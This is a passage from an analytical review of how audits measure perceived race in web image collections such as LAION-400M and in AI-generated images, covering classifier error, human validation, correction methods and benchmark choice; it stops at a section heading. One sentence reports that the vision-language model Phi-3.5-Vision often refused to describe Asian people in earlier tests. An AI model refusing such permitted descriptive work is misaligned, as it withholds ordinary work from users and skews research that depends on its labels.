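The method is meant for classifier labels that serve as the outcome. An auditor who wants to use race as a predictor can often rewrite the quantity of interest as a ratio of two averages that the method can correct. For example, the share of Black people who appear with crime captions equals the share of all people pictured who are Black and have a crime caption, divided by the share of all people pictured who are Black. The captions are known and coders can label race, so the auditor can correct each share before dividing.

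### The coders' labels are the target

All of these corrections move the result towards the figure the coders would have reached by labelling the whole collection. If coders miss a fifth of self-identified Latinos, as Feliciano's students did, a perfectly corrected audit will miss them too. Hand-coding more people narrows the interval around the coders' figure but does not correct their errors.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) presents a method that accounts for coders' mistakes. Two coders label everyone in the sample, and an expert decides the correct label for a random subset. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels in the same kind of formula to correct the classifier. In the paper's tests, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels.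 The expert may concentrate on cases where the coders disagree, but also has to review some where they agree, because both coders can make the same mistake.

Chew and Williams say that for subjective judgements the result is the label their procedure would assign, and that treating this label as true in any further sense requires a separate assumption. For perceived race, using an expert may even make the measurement worse, because a single ruling hides disagreement among viewers, as a majority vote does. A better choice for Y would be the share of coders who chose "Latino", which the formulas allow.

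To estimate self-identified race instead, an auditor could replace the expert's labels with people's own answers. But the people in a web collection who can be found and agree to answer are not a random sample, so the auditor would no longer know the probabilities the correction depends on.

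## What did the audit of LAION-400M find, and how far can it be trusted?

Girrbach and colleagues put a race label on almost 200 million bounding boxes in LAION-400M and hand-coded 648 images to check the labels. With so many boxes, sampling error is negligible, so the audit's reliability depends almost entirely on how accurate the labels are.

Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, warns that the dataset is "non-curated", although an automatic filter dropped every image-text pair that scored below 0.3 on CLIP, an OpenAI model that rates how well a text fits a picture. Girrbach and colleagues worked with a copy from September 2022, when about 91% of the pairs were still available, so dead links are a much smaller problem here than in the LAION-5B sample.

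### How Girrbach and colleagues made the labels

An off-the-shelf detector drew 276.8 million boxes around people in LAION-400M (an appendix gives 267.4 million). Girrbach and colleagues tested the detector on two image sets in which humans had already drawn such boxes. One came from *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), for which annotators described people in a web dataset of 3.3 million captioned pictures. The detector found 98% of the marked people in that set and 95% in the other. Differences by ethnicity or skin tone were small and went in opposite directions in the two sets, so the detector is probably not a major source of racial bias.

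The audit removed about 77 million boxes with a side under 30 pixels, leaving 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. The dataset's images are only 256 pixels wide, so this excluded anyone who takes up less than about an eighth of the width. The racial composition of the people in the removed boxes is unknown.

Girrbach and colleagues next needed labelled examples to train a race classifier. For each of seven groups (Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White), they listed country names and related terms and retrieved the images whose captions contained one of them. They then sampled a million person boxes per group, leaving out boxes where the person's gender was unclear. Three small vision-language models labelled each box, and the researchers kept it only if all three chose the group that matched the keyword. If the caption contained "India",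 for example, all three had to choose South Asian.

Only about 33.5% of the boxes retrieved for the Black category passed this test, and only 2.7% of those retrieved for the Latino category. Girrbach and colleagues took 25,000 of the passing boxes for each group and added 25,000 that all three models had labelled unclear. They trained a network of the same general type as CLIP on 80% of these boxes, then used it to label all 199.9 million.

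The keyword lists affect who can pass. Jamaica and Haiti are on the Latino list because the lists follow United Nations regions. A Black man retrieved through the word "Jamaica" therefore fails if the models correctly call him Black, and can pass only if all three call him Latino. A Black Londoner retrieved through "United Kingdom", which is on the White list, likewise can pass only if all three call him White. Both could still pass if retrieved through another keyword, such as "African". But the procedure favours people who look the way their country's list predicts, the kind of stereotype that Khan and Fu suspected in older face datasets.

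One of the three models was Phi-3.5-Vision, which often refused to describe Asian people in the *VISTA* tests. If it also refused to label some East Asian people here, the training set would still contain 25,000 East Asian boxes, but only ones that this model had labeled.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The classifier reproduced 87.3% of the labels in a test set of 20,000 boxes. (The main text gives 87.4%, which is the figure for the validation set according to the appendix.) Sensitivity was 92% for Middle Eastern and 91% for Latino boxes, but 86% for East Asian and 84% for Southeast Asian boxes. The classifier often confused the two Asian groups with each other.

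Face classifiers usually do worst on Latinos. The 91% here is so high largely because stricter selection leaves easier faces, and the selection was strictest for Latinos. Test boxes had to pass the same unanimous vote as the training boxes, so the Latino test set consists of the one box in 37 that looked Latino to three different models. Some of the other 36 showed people who weren't Latino, or whose race nobody could judge. But many must have shown Latinos who don't look typically Latino, and the test doesn't measure how well the classifier does on them.

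Unlike LAION-400M, the test set also contains equal numbers from each group. On the test set, 92% of the boxes labelled Middle Eastern had that reference label, which corresponds to a false positive rate of about 1.1%. In a collection that is 2% Middle Eastern, the same error rates would make only 62% of the Middle Eastern labels correct.

The human check avoids the first problem because it didn't require the labellers to agree. Two people labelled 648 images from the collection. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.638 between a person and the classifier, and was 0.654 between the two people. If all eight labels were about equally common, the classifier matched a person on about 68% of the images, and the two people matched each other on about 70%. The margin of error on each kappa is around 0.04, so the classifier may be as good as a second human labeller, or slightly worse.

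Most disagreement was among the labels White, Latino and Middle Eastern, and between East and Southeast Asian. The two people also disagreed with each other about who was Black or Latino, and who was Middle Eastern or South Asian. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that perceived race is to a substantial degree subjective. That is fair, but a classifier that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other can still bias a count, because it can repeat the same mistake across millions of images, whereas disagreements between two people may largely cancel out.

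Girrbach and colleagues stratified the 648 images by the classifier's own race and gender labels, which ensures enough examples of rare groups. They acknowledge that this made the two people agree more than the annotators in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* did. In a random sample, the classifier would label more than half the boxes unclear, and the two kappas could be quite different.

To estimate from this sample what share of Latinos the classifier recognises, a researcher would also have to weight the images. If each of the eight labels got 81 images, each image labelled White would represent about 690,000 boxes, each image labelled Black about 170,000, and each unclear one about 1.3 million. If people saw a Latino in four of the 81 "White" images, that would suggest the classifier had mislabelled nearly three million Latino boxes as White.

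### How White is the collection?

About 28% of the boxes were labeled White, roughly four times as many as were labeled Black. The percentages in the published chart are shares of all 199.9 million kept boxes, including the more than half that came out as unclear. If 52% of the boxes are unclear, then 58% of the boxes with a race label are labeled White and about 15% are labeled Black.

With the same 52%, the worst-case bounds on the White share of all kept boxes are 28% and 80%. Including the 77 million small boxes widens the range to 20–86%.

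These bounds alone don't prove that White people outnumber Black people, since up to 59% of the kept boxes could show someone Black. But the finding that White people are by far the larger group is still safe. For the two groups to be equal, the Black share of the unclear boxes would have to be 40 percentage points higher than the White share, whereas among the labelled boxes it is 43 points lower. Blur and turned backs could hardly reverse the pattern so completely. The factor of four is not safe, though, because the true ratio would be 2.8 if the unclear boxes were 40% White and 20% Black.

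Girrbach and colleagues think the White share is probably higher than they measured, because on the test set the classifier wrongly labeled White people "unclear" more often than it did other groups. But across the whole collection, boxes with a high score for "Black" also tend to have a high score for "unclear", which could mean that the classifier fails to label many Black people and that the White share is lower than measured. Dark pictures might also produce this correlation. Neither result shows how many people the classifier failed to label.

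Errors in the opposite direction could be just as important. On the test set, the classifier gave a race to 17% of the boxes that all three models had called unclear. At the test set's error rates, a measured unclear share of 52% would mean a true share of 61%. About a tenth of all boxes would then have a race label they shouldn't have, which is more than the share labelled Black.

Yet when Girrbach and colleagues compared the classifier with people, it used "unclear" too often. The two checks disagree because they use different standards. The "unclear" labels in the test set came from three models instructed to answer only when there were visual cues, and people were evidently more willing to guess. The people's standard is better for an audit of what viewers see.

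Some unclear boxes contain no person, or show someone from behind, and these do not belong in a count of perceived race. If viewers could judge a third of the unclear boxes, about 65% of all boxes would show a person of recognisable race, and between 43% and 69% of those people would be White. The middle of this range seems more likely than either end, so White people are probably a majority of those whose race viewers can recognise.

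This majority also depends on who counts as White. If viewers would describe a fifth of the people labelled "White" as Latino or Middle Eastern, the White share of the labelled boxes would fall from 58% to 47%, though White would still be the largest group by a wide margin.

Studies with other classifiers give similar results. *Facial Demography Analysis of the LAION Dataset* applied FairFace to more than 37,000 faces from a later LAION dataset and found White people heavily overrepresented. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found a White majority in LAION-5B with both of their classifiers. FairFace has no "unclear" option and looks only at faces, so it fails in different ways from a classifier that looks at whole people. Girrbach and colleagues found a similar composition, with somewhat more White people, in CC12M, a set of 12 million web images. Because they used their own classifier again,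 this is evidence that the datasets are similar but doesn't test whether the labels are accurate.

### Who appears with words about crime

Girrbach and colleagues selected images whose captions contained at least one of 63 crime-related words. They left out images with no clear race label and images showing people of different races. The share of Middle Eastern people was 206% higher in the selected images than in the whole dataset, the share of Black people was 51% higher, and the share of White people was 22% lower.

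The difference between the Middle Eastern and Black figures overstates how much harder the first is to explain by classifier error, because a few false positives can triple the share of a rare group. The calculation below estimates how often the classifier would have to mislabel people in crime pictures to produce the whole excess if there were no real association. It assumes that 4% of race-labelled images show Middle Eastern people, which is a guess, and that 15% show Black people, which comes from the box counts.

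| | Middle Eastern | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Published excess with crime words | +206% | +51% |
| Assumed share of all race-labelled images | 4% | 15% |
| Resulting share with crime words | 12% | 23% |
| False positive rate on the test set | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| False positive rate that would create the excess | about 10% | about 10% |

To produce the whole excess in either case, the classifier would have to give the label to about one in ten people outside the group, around ten times its rate on the test set. The test set is easy, so the ordinary rate in the collection is probably higher than 1%, but a rise to about 10% in crime pictures alone seems unlikely. A rate of 5% is more plausible and would account for almost half of each excess.

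The classifier's failure to recognise some people could also contribute to the excess. If it recognised 60% of Black people in ordinary pictures and 90% in crime pictures, perhaps because mugshots show the face from the front, this alone would create an excess of 50%. To produce the excess found for Middle Eastern people, it would have to recognise 30% of them in ordinary pictures and 90% in crime pictures, which seems unlikely.

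The published figures may instead be too low. If the classifier's error rates on the test set held for all pictures, the true excess for Middle Eastern people would be over 280%, because false positives add the same small share of wrongly labelled people to both sides of the comparison, which shrinks the measured excess. The directions of both associations are therefore probably right, with more certainty for Middle Eastern people, but the sizes could be wrong by a factor of two.

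The word list is another source of doubt. A caption that contains "corruption" may belong to a picture of a politician who promises to fight it. "Battery" is listed as a crime against persons, but on the web it usually means a power source. "Terrorist" and "assault" (as in "assault rifle") will bring in a lot of war reporting, which could explain much of the Middle Eastern figure. Recalculating that figure without those two words would be quick and would need no new labels. Images with people of different races are also excluded, so a picture of a White officer arresting a Black man does not count.

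CLIP's filter may have strengthened the association too. Girrbach and colleagues cite earlier tests in which CLIP disproportionately misclassified photographs of Black people into crime-related categories. If the same tendency raised CLIP's match scores for crime captions paired with pictures of Black people, the filter would have kept more of those pairs. The association would then be real in LAION-400M, and models would learn from it, but it would be stronger there than it is on the web.

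### Could the classifier have learned from the setting?

Captions determined which boxes the classifier learned from, although it never sees the captions themselves. The boxes show clothes and some background as well as faces. Pictures with "Iraq" or "Syria" in the caption include many news photographs of soldiers and ruined streets, so a network trained to recognise the people in them as Middle Eastern may learn to use camouflage and rubble as clues. It would then also tend to label an American soldier in a dusty street Middle Eastern. This error would be differential, because captions of such pictures are more likely than most to contain words like "terrorist".

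Requiring three models to agree doesn't prevent this, because all three are given the same clothes and background. Girrbach and colleagues balanced the training boxes by keyword as far as they could, so no single country should dominate. That helps if the misleading clues come from one country, but not if several countries on a list appear mainly in war reporting.

Girrbach and colleagues inspected the errors of their gender classifier, a network similar to their race classifier and trained on the same kind of boxes. They found that it sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden. They report no comparable inspection for race.

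Several of the audit's checks come close to the question without answering it:

- The 20,000 test boxes came from the same keyword searches as the training boxes, so any misleading clue would work equally well on both.
- Accepting only labels with high scores left the main findings unchanged, but a network can be very sure that a man in desert camouflage is Middle Eastern.
- The human check covers the right collection, but its results are broken down by race and gender, not by caption.

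The setting may therefore affect the race labels, but nobody has measured whether it does. Such an effect could distort the crime results much more than the overall racial composition, because soldiers and suspects make up a small part of the 200 million boxes.

Whether relying on clothing is an error depends on what the classifier is meant to measure. A classifier of perceived race should respond to a headscarf or a robe to some extent, because viewers also use them to guess where someone is from. It makes an error when it relies on them more than viewers do.

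### Sentiment and topics

Girrbach and colleagues also used these labels to compare the tone of captions, which they scored with VADER, a program that rates text as positive or negative using a word list and some rules. Leaving out neutral captions, 40% of those for images of people labelled Middle Eastern were negative, the highest share of any group. The share was 33% for men of all groups and 21% for women. War reporting is full of negative words, so the result for Middle Eastern people largely repeats the crime finding and would be distorted by the same mislabelled soldiers.

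For the other comparison, a vision-language model wrote a description of every person, and Girrbach and colleagues looked for topics that were more common in one group's descriptions than in the descriptions overall. Black men were associated with basketball and American football, Middle Eastern men with Islam, firearms and the military, South Asian men with cricket and kabaddi, and White men with ice hockey and men's health. The topics for White people also included generic ones such as ageing, pregnancy and flowers, which Girrbach and colleagues interpret as a sign that White people are the default in the dataset.

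The regional topics are partly circular because, as Girrbach and colleagues point out, they built the training set on the link between groups and regions. If the classifier uses a cricket bat as a clue to South Asian identity, "cricket" will appear among the South Asian topics even if the actual link is weaker. The topics for White people are less open to this objection, since nothing in the keyword lists favours flowers. But the models that labelled race and the model that described the people may share some stereotypes, and one of the three labelling models came from the same family as the describing model.

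### From the data to the models

Many researchers assume that image models pick up their biases from their training pictures. Girrbach and colleagues found that the pictures predict the models' gender biases fairly well.

They took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "client". For each word they found the captions containing it, kept the images that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share with women. Then they measured the same leaning in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M:

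d = (average similarity of the word to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) / standard deviation of the similarities

A positive d means that the model places the word closer to women. Across all the words, the data explained 57 to 71% of the variation in d, depending on which pictures of women and men the researchers used. They also made 100 pictures per word with the image generator Stable Diffusion and counted the women. The data explained 63 to 64% of the variation in these counts.

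Labelling error is not much of a threat to this result. The gender classifier was right on 97% of its test set and 95% of the boxes from *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, and in the human check it never confused men with women. Random errors would only make the relationship look weaker.

How to interpret this link between the data and the models' bias is less certain. Girrbach and colleagues wrote in their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, that the bias is "linearly explained" by the data, but the current version of the paper uses the safer word "predicts". The counts from LAION-400M predicted Stable Diffusion's bias about as well as CLIP's, even though Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B instead. Counts from any large collection of English web images would probably have predicted it nearly as well, because nurses, for example, are mostly women in all of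 them. Showing that these pictures cause the bias would require changing the share of women in the data and training the model again.

The test was inconclusive for race, which Girrbach and colleagues attribute to the small number of images that combine the words with people who aren't White. If a word has 100 images with a race label, perhaps 15 show Black people, and the margin of error on that share is about 7 percentage points. Labelling error adds to the noise. If half of the variation in the measured racial shares were noise, a relationship as strong as the one for gender, around 64%, would appear as 32%. The available labels and word counts were therefore insufficient to tell whether racial bias passes from data to models.

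Other studies that Girrbach and colleagues review suggest that the relationship may be complicated for race. In one, some large CLIP-type models became 65% more likely to label Black men "criminal" when their training data grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, while some smaller models became less likely to. If so, counting the training pictures would not be enough to predict a model's racial bias.

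### Which boxes to code next

The improvement that takes the least work would be to hand-code 1,000 random boxes from the unclear half of the collection, noting whether each contains a person and, if so, which race the coder sees. This would estimate the share of unclear boxes that show White people to within about 3 percentage points, or 1.6 points of all kept boxes, and would replace the range of 28 to 80% with a usable estimate. Coding a few hundred more boxes for each race label, weighted by how common the label is, would correct for mistakes among the labelled boxes. The 648 images already coded could serve as a start.

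The crime results need a separate sample, with 1,000 people of recognisable race from crime captions and 1,000 from the rest. If Black people made up 15% of one group and 23% of the other, coders working without the classifier could measure the difference to within about 3.5 points. For Middle Eastern people, with shares of 4% and 12%, they could measure it to within about 2.5 points. The coders should see the box but not the caption, and the sample must include boxes that the classifier called unclear.

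To test whether the classifier depends on the setting, researchers could blank out the faces in those boxes and run it again. If it still labels many of the soldiers Middle Eastern, it is relying on something other than their faces. Girrbach and colleagues release the boxes publicly and provide the race labels and the classifier on request, so another team could do this without repeating the audit.

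## How do audits of face datasets and generated images deal with classification error?

Girrbach and colleagues checked their race labels against human labels but did not use the results to adjust their figures. Most other audits of face datasets and AI-generated images do the same or less. Lafargue and colleagues went further and built the classifier's error rate into a significance test.

### A test that allows for labelling errors

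The test covers gender, age and skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, but not race, though the same method could be used for race.

Lafargue and colleagues tried the test on two datasets. One has 10,000 artificial faces from the company Generated Photos, which aimed for almost equal numbers of White, Black, Asian and Latino faces. The other is a random sample of 1,500 pictures from CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. Three non-experts labelled every face for gender and skin type. They rarely agreed on skin types III and IV, so the researchers merged the two. The researchers could then compare the test's results with those from labelling every face by hand.

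FairFace labeled gender correctly for 97% of the CelebA faces and 94% of the artificial ones. The researchers trained a network on some of the hand labels to classify skin type. It was right for 76% of the artificial faces but at most 65% of the CelebA faces.

The first version of the test checks whether a group's share matches a benchmark, such as 50% for women. If the classifier is 90% accurate for the group, the procedure replaces a random 10% of its labels with random draws from the benchmark distribution. It then runs three standard significance tests, repeats both steps many times and takes the median p-value for each test. The group fails if at least two of the three tests reject the benchmark.

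Replacing labels this way always moves the measured share towards the benchmark, whatever errors the classifier makes. The news archive in the earlier example is 5% Latino but measured as 7.05%. If the benchmark is also 5%, the procedure only lowers the measured share to 6.94%, so with 1,000 faces the test will usually reject a collection that matches the benchmark exactly. If the benchmark is 7%, the collection passes, although its true Latino share is more than a quarter below the benchmark. Solving for the true share would give the right answer in both cases.

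The second version compares the skin types of men and women. It randomly swaps the gender labels of some faces, at the labels' error rate. But if 5% of the faces labelled female are men and 5% of those labelled male are women, these errors already shrink the measured difference to 90% of the real one, and swapping another 5% shrinks it to 81%. A correction should make the measured difference larger. The next step is sounder because it replaces some skin-type labels with draws from hand-labelled faces of the same gender.

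The procedure mostly makes the audit more lenient. Of 135 tests against a benchmark, the datasets passed 20 with the adjustment and 6 without it. In the comparisons of men and women, the adjustment changed 88 of 126 results, 84 of them towards finding no difference. Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge this in the second version and say they would rather encourage people to use the tool than catch every bias. They hope companies will use it to check training data under the European Union's AI Act, but a company that wants its dataset to pass would have reason to prefer a lenient test.

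The method also treats the hand labels as correct. The annotators put 31% of the men in the CelebA sample in the lightest skin type, but only 2% of the women. Make-up or lighting may explain part of this, but the gap is so large that a second set of annotators should label the sample before anyone describes it as a bias in the dataset.

### MONET's labels

MONET is an open set of 103.8 million captioned images for training image generators. About 13% of the images are AI-generated. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to label a random sample of about five million images. They prompted it to look for specific visual evidence before choosing a label, and to answer "unknown" if there was too little.

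The labels include gender, age, skin type and "cultural origin", but not race. Under the prompt, the model should judge cultural origin from cues such as local clothing, buildings and signs. The model could therefore label a Black Londoner outside a terraced house as European. That may describe the scene fairly, but cultural origin labels don't show how many Black people are in the dataset. The options also overlap, since they include both "european" and "italian".

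Gender came out roughly balanced, and most skin tones were labelled type 3 or 4, the middle of the Fitzpatrick scale. Some of this clustering may come from asking the model for one mean skin type per image, since a picture of one person of type 1 and one of type 6 would be labelled 3 or 4. The model may also give a middle value instead of "unknown" when its prediction is uncertain.

Aubin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has verified these labels at scale, and they leave a comparison with other models or human reviewers to future work. With five million images, the sampling error is negligible, so hand-coding even 1,000 of them would have added more information than labelling another million automatically.

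The lack of validation matters because Aubin and colleagues suggest using the labels to rebalance the training data. Suppose 10% of the pictures show dark-skinned people and the model recognises half of them. Someone who trusts the labels and wants a share of 20% will give the recognised pictures, 5% of the total, four times their normal weight. The real share will then be about 24%, and each recognised picture will count almost five times as much as each missed one. If the model mostly recognises people in bright light or traditional dress, the generator will learn to depict dark-skinned people mainly from those pictures.

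### Faces that belong to nobody

An auditor of generated faces can measure only perceived race, and the classifier still makes mistakes. But there are no dead links, and the auditor can ask for one person per picture, facing the camera, and make as many pictures as the budget allows.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) showed in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* that classification errors can distort measurements of even an easy attribute like gender. Crowd workers labelled about 9,000 images from each of two face generators by gender and by whether the person had black hair. A gender classifier with about 97% accuracy still misjudged one generator's gender share by 4.98% of its true value, or about three percentage points if the true share is 60%. That error is larger than the fairness improvements of 0.32 to 2.35% that earlier papers had reported.

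Their correction solves the formula given earlier for the true share instead of the measured one, using the classifier's accuracy for each gender. This reduced the error from 4.98% to 0.62%. For Stable Diffusion, with a different classifier, one error fell from 9.14% to 0.05%. Conditions were favourable because there were only two groups and the researchers measured the error rates on celebrity portraits, which resemble the generated faces. For race, an auditor would need a full matrix of error rates, including rates for Latinos, which are hard to measure well.

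### An audit of three generators

The most detailed recent audit of race in generated images is *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which tested Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. It reports how reliable its labels are but does not correct for classification error.

The audit borrowed its approach from American discrimination law, where courts accept as evidence neutral facts that correlate with race, such as names or neighbourhoods. Its prompts never mention race, but ask for an ID-style photo of a person with a certain job, from a certain place or with a certain surname. Each generator produced 15,000 images, 100 for each of 50 prompts of each kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, labelled each person White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other, with no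 option for unclear cases.

Mucher and colleagues then compared the labels for each prompt with US census data for that job, place or surname. They used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares:

distance = ½ × Σ |share in the images − share in the census|

A distance of 0.31 means that 31% of the images would have to show someone of a different race to match the census. The table gives averages over the prompts.

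| Prompts | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

All three generators underrepresented Black people relative to the census. Imagen produced 172 images that Gemini labelled Black, about 1% of its total. It fell short of the census share of Black people for every prompt where that share was above 5%. All three generators came close to the census for surnames that clearly indicate a national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim.

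Mucher and colleagues also looked for differences within groups. Stable Diffusion gave people labelled Black much darker skin than the other two generators did. In all three generators, pictures labelled Black resembled one another more than pictures of other groups did, which they see as a possible sign of stereotyping. Labelling error could contribute to this similarity. If Gemini labels only a narrow type of face as Black, the faces with that label will look alike even if the generator's Black faces vary more.

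### What the Hispanic labels do to the distances

Mucher and colleagues checked Gemini's labels by having two team members label 300 random images. Cohen's kappa was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between a person and Gemini. For the Hispanic category, Fleiss' kappa among all three was only 0.463. When they disagreed about whether someone was Hispanic, the other label was White in 59% of cases and Asian in 33%. Gemini tended to label as Hispanic some people whom the human coders saw as White. Mucher and colleagues say this limits the accuracy of their distances.

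Labelling errors can make a generator look further from the census than it is, or closer. Suppose the census shares are 60% White, 19% Hispanic, 12% Black, 6% Asian and 3% other, and a generator matches them exactly. If Gemini labels a tenth of the White faces Hispanic, the measured distance will be 0.06 instead of 0. Now suppose another generator replaces all the Hispanic people with White ones. The true distance is 0.19, but the same error rate lowers the measured distance to 0.11.

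Chance also adds to the distance. With 100 images per prompt, a generator that drew people at random according to these census shares would still average a distance of about 0.06. The difference of 0.002 between Flux Schnell and Imagen is therefore meaningless, but Stable Diffusion's distance is 0.14 higher, which is probably too much for either classification error or chance to explain.

The direction of Gemini's error also affects how far each finding can be trusted. Mucher and colleagues report that Imagen shows too many Hispanic people for prompts about places, but Gemini's error could account for some or all of that excess. Their finding that Stable Diffusion shows too few is stronger, since the error would tend to hide such a shortage. The result for Black people is the most reliable. If a tenth of Imagen's pictures had shown Black people, Gemini would have had to miss almost nine out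 of ten of them to produce the reported result.

### Why faces made to order are easy to classify

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (October 2026) report much better accuracy in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*. They needed a classifier to measure how well their method makes generated groups of people more diverse. To test classifiers, they asked two image generators for pictures such as "a group of three Black women" and treated the race in the prompt as the correct label. On 1,832 faces, FairFace was right 95.7% of the time, CLIP 95.3%, and DeepFace 87.7%.

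Faces generated from prompts that specify a race are easier to classify than the faces an audit has to classify. When a prompt asks for a Black woman, the generator tends to produce someone whom most people would recognise as Black. A prompt for a nurse doesn't specify a race, so the face can be more ambiguous. Testing a classifier on the first kind of image therefore gives little evidence of its accuracy on ambiguous faces in the second.

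Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön also limited the test to the White, Black, Asian and Indian groups. They dropped Latino and Middle Eastern because earlier work had found that classifiers confuse them. Leaving out such groups can raise measured accuracy considerably. When Atabuzzaman and Thomas tested the vision-language model LLaVA on tight crops of real FairFace photographs, it correctly classified 89% of Black faces but only 24% of Latino and 22% of Middle Eastern ones. Its accuracy over all seven groups was 56%, but it would have been 85% over the White, Black, Indian and East Asian faces alone.

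The artificial faces that Lafargue and colleagues used provide similar evidence. The company designed the set to be about a quarter Latino, and FairFace labelled 22% of it Latino, even though it had recognised only about a quarter of Latinos in real photographs from outside its training data. Other faces wrongly labelled Latino may partly offset the Latino faces it missed, but the simplest explanation is that the artificial Latino faces have the features a classifier uses to label a face Latino.

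The three classifiers in the October study also agreed closely with one another, but this is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because stereotyped faces are easy for all of them to classify. CLIP is also not independent of the generators, since both use versions of it to interpret prompts. If CLIP associates the word "Indian" with a certain kind of face, the generator may draw that kind of face and the classifier may then recognise it as Indian.

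The test better suits the study's main purpose, checking whether the method can turn a face into an Asian one, for example, because the altered faces probably resemble those made to order. But the study compares the altered faces with pictures from the unaltered generators, on which the classifier may do worse.

Matching human labels is a harder test. For *BiasIG* (2026), ten trained annotators from several racial groups labelled 1,000 generated images, and CLIP matched their race labels only 71% of the time. The best of the other models with listed results reached 89%. The studies may have used different versions of CLIP as well as different categories, so the test images may not explain the whole gap between 71% and 95%.

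*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) merged Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces into "Others" for its audit of eight generators, because FairFace did much worse on Latino and Indian faces than on the other groups in a test on real photographs. Human raters had similar trouble. The study's 19 raters recognised White, Black and Asian faces 89 to 97% of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern ones. The merger makes the labels more reliable but hides any differences among the three groups.

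### Choosing a benchmark

A perfectly accurate count still needs something to be compared with. Suppose 8% of a generator's pictures of lawyers show Black people. The verdict depends on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Black share | Verdict on 8% |
|---|---|---|
| US lawyers | 5% | 60% too many |
| US population | about 12% | A third too few |
| World population | at least 15% | Almost half too few |
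| Equal shares of FairFace's seven groups | 14% | Over 40% too few |
| Equal shares of four groups | 25% | Two-thirds too few |

If 8% of the people in a collection are Black, a classifier that correctly labels 85% of them and mislabels 2% of everyone else as Black would measure their share as 8.6%. In this example, the choice of benchmark matters far more than the labelling error.

The choice of benchmark can also reverse a ranking. In the audit by Mucher and colleagues, Stable Diffusion was the furthest from the US census, partly because it produced many Asian faces. They point out that Asians make up a much larger share of the world's population than of the US population, so Stable Diffusion might well have been the closest match to world population. They don't recommend a benchmark. They suggest that one school district might want pictures that match its own population, while another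 might want a larger share of the lawyers pictured to be Black than is the case in reality.

Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, reviewed research on fairness in image generators and found some studies that used equal shares as the target and others that used real-world statistics. Many studies measure the distance to a target without defining how close is close enough. Setting a tolerance would help, but it would make labelling error more important. Suppose the tolerance is five percentage points and a generator exactly matches a benchmark of 30% Latino. If the classifier correctly identified 65% of Latinos and mislabelled 4% of others as Latino, the measured share would be 22.3% and the generator would fail.

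Other studies use more specific benchmarks. *BAFIS* (2026) compares the gender shares in pictures of occupations with German employment statistics. It can't do the same for race, because official German statistics don't record it. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) compares the race and gender of the people in each picture with the actual race and gender of the people the prompt refers to. This suits prompts about historical events, for which neither equal shares nor today's population would be an accurate benchmark.

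*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) lets users choose the target, from equal shares to real-world statistics. A language model looks up the statistics and returns them with sources and a confidence level. This makes the choice of target visible, but a wrong figure would distort the target as a classifier's errors distort the count.

Even official benchmarks can be uncertain or measure something different from what the classifier labels. Lafargue and colleagues' test needs a single number for each skin type's share of the world population. They list 19% for type V, though their sources give ranges as wide as 15 to 25%. Mucher and colleagues use census figures, which record self-identified race, but Gemini labels perceived race, so a generator that matched the US population perfectly could still seem to show too few Latinos.

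### How the audits compare

| Audit | Target | Classifier | Validation | Correction for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lafargue and colleagues | Gender, age and skin type, against 50% women and world figures | FairFace and their own network | Gender and skin type hand-labelled for all images | Random changes to labels, mostly making the test more lenient |
| Aubin and colleagues | Gender, age, skin type and cultural origin, no benchmark | Qwen3-VL-8B | None at scale | None |
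| Teo and colleagues | Gender and black hair, against equal shares | Several image classifiers and CLIP | About 20,000 hand-labelled generated images | Solves for the true share |
| Mucher and colleagues | Perceived race, against the US census | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 300 images, two coders | None |
| Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön | Perceived race and gender, against equal shares | FairFace | 1,832 faces made to order | None |
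| Wei and colleagues | Perceived race, gender and age, against world population | FairFace | Real photographs, faces made to order and 19 raters | None, but merges hard groups |

The two audits that adjust for error do not cover race. Mucher and colleagues could use coders' labels for a random sample to estimate Gemini's average error and correct their results, as in prediction-powered inference. But their 300 images are too few, with about 100 per generator and less than one for each combination of prompt and generator. If Gemini and the coders disagree in 12% of images about whether someone is Hispanic, the correction for each generator would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points with 100 images and about 2 points with 1,000.

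That would correct each generator's overall shares, but not its result for a single prompt, because Gemini's error rate may differ between pictures of people from Baltimore and pictures of software developers. For the most important prompts, it is easier to label the pictures by hand. A coder can label all 100 pictures of "a person from Baltimore" in well under an hour.

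## Should auditors infer race from faces, and what could replace it?

Scraped web collections, unlike sets of generated faces, show real people who were never asked whether software could guess their race. Some critics doubt that researchers should assign races to faces at all. Researchers who do so reply that they need race labels to find racial bias in AI models and trace its source.

### The case against labelling

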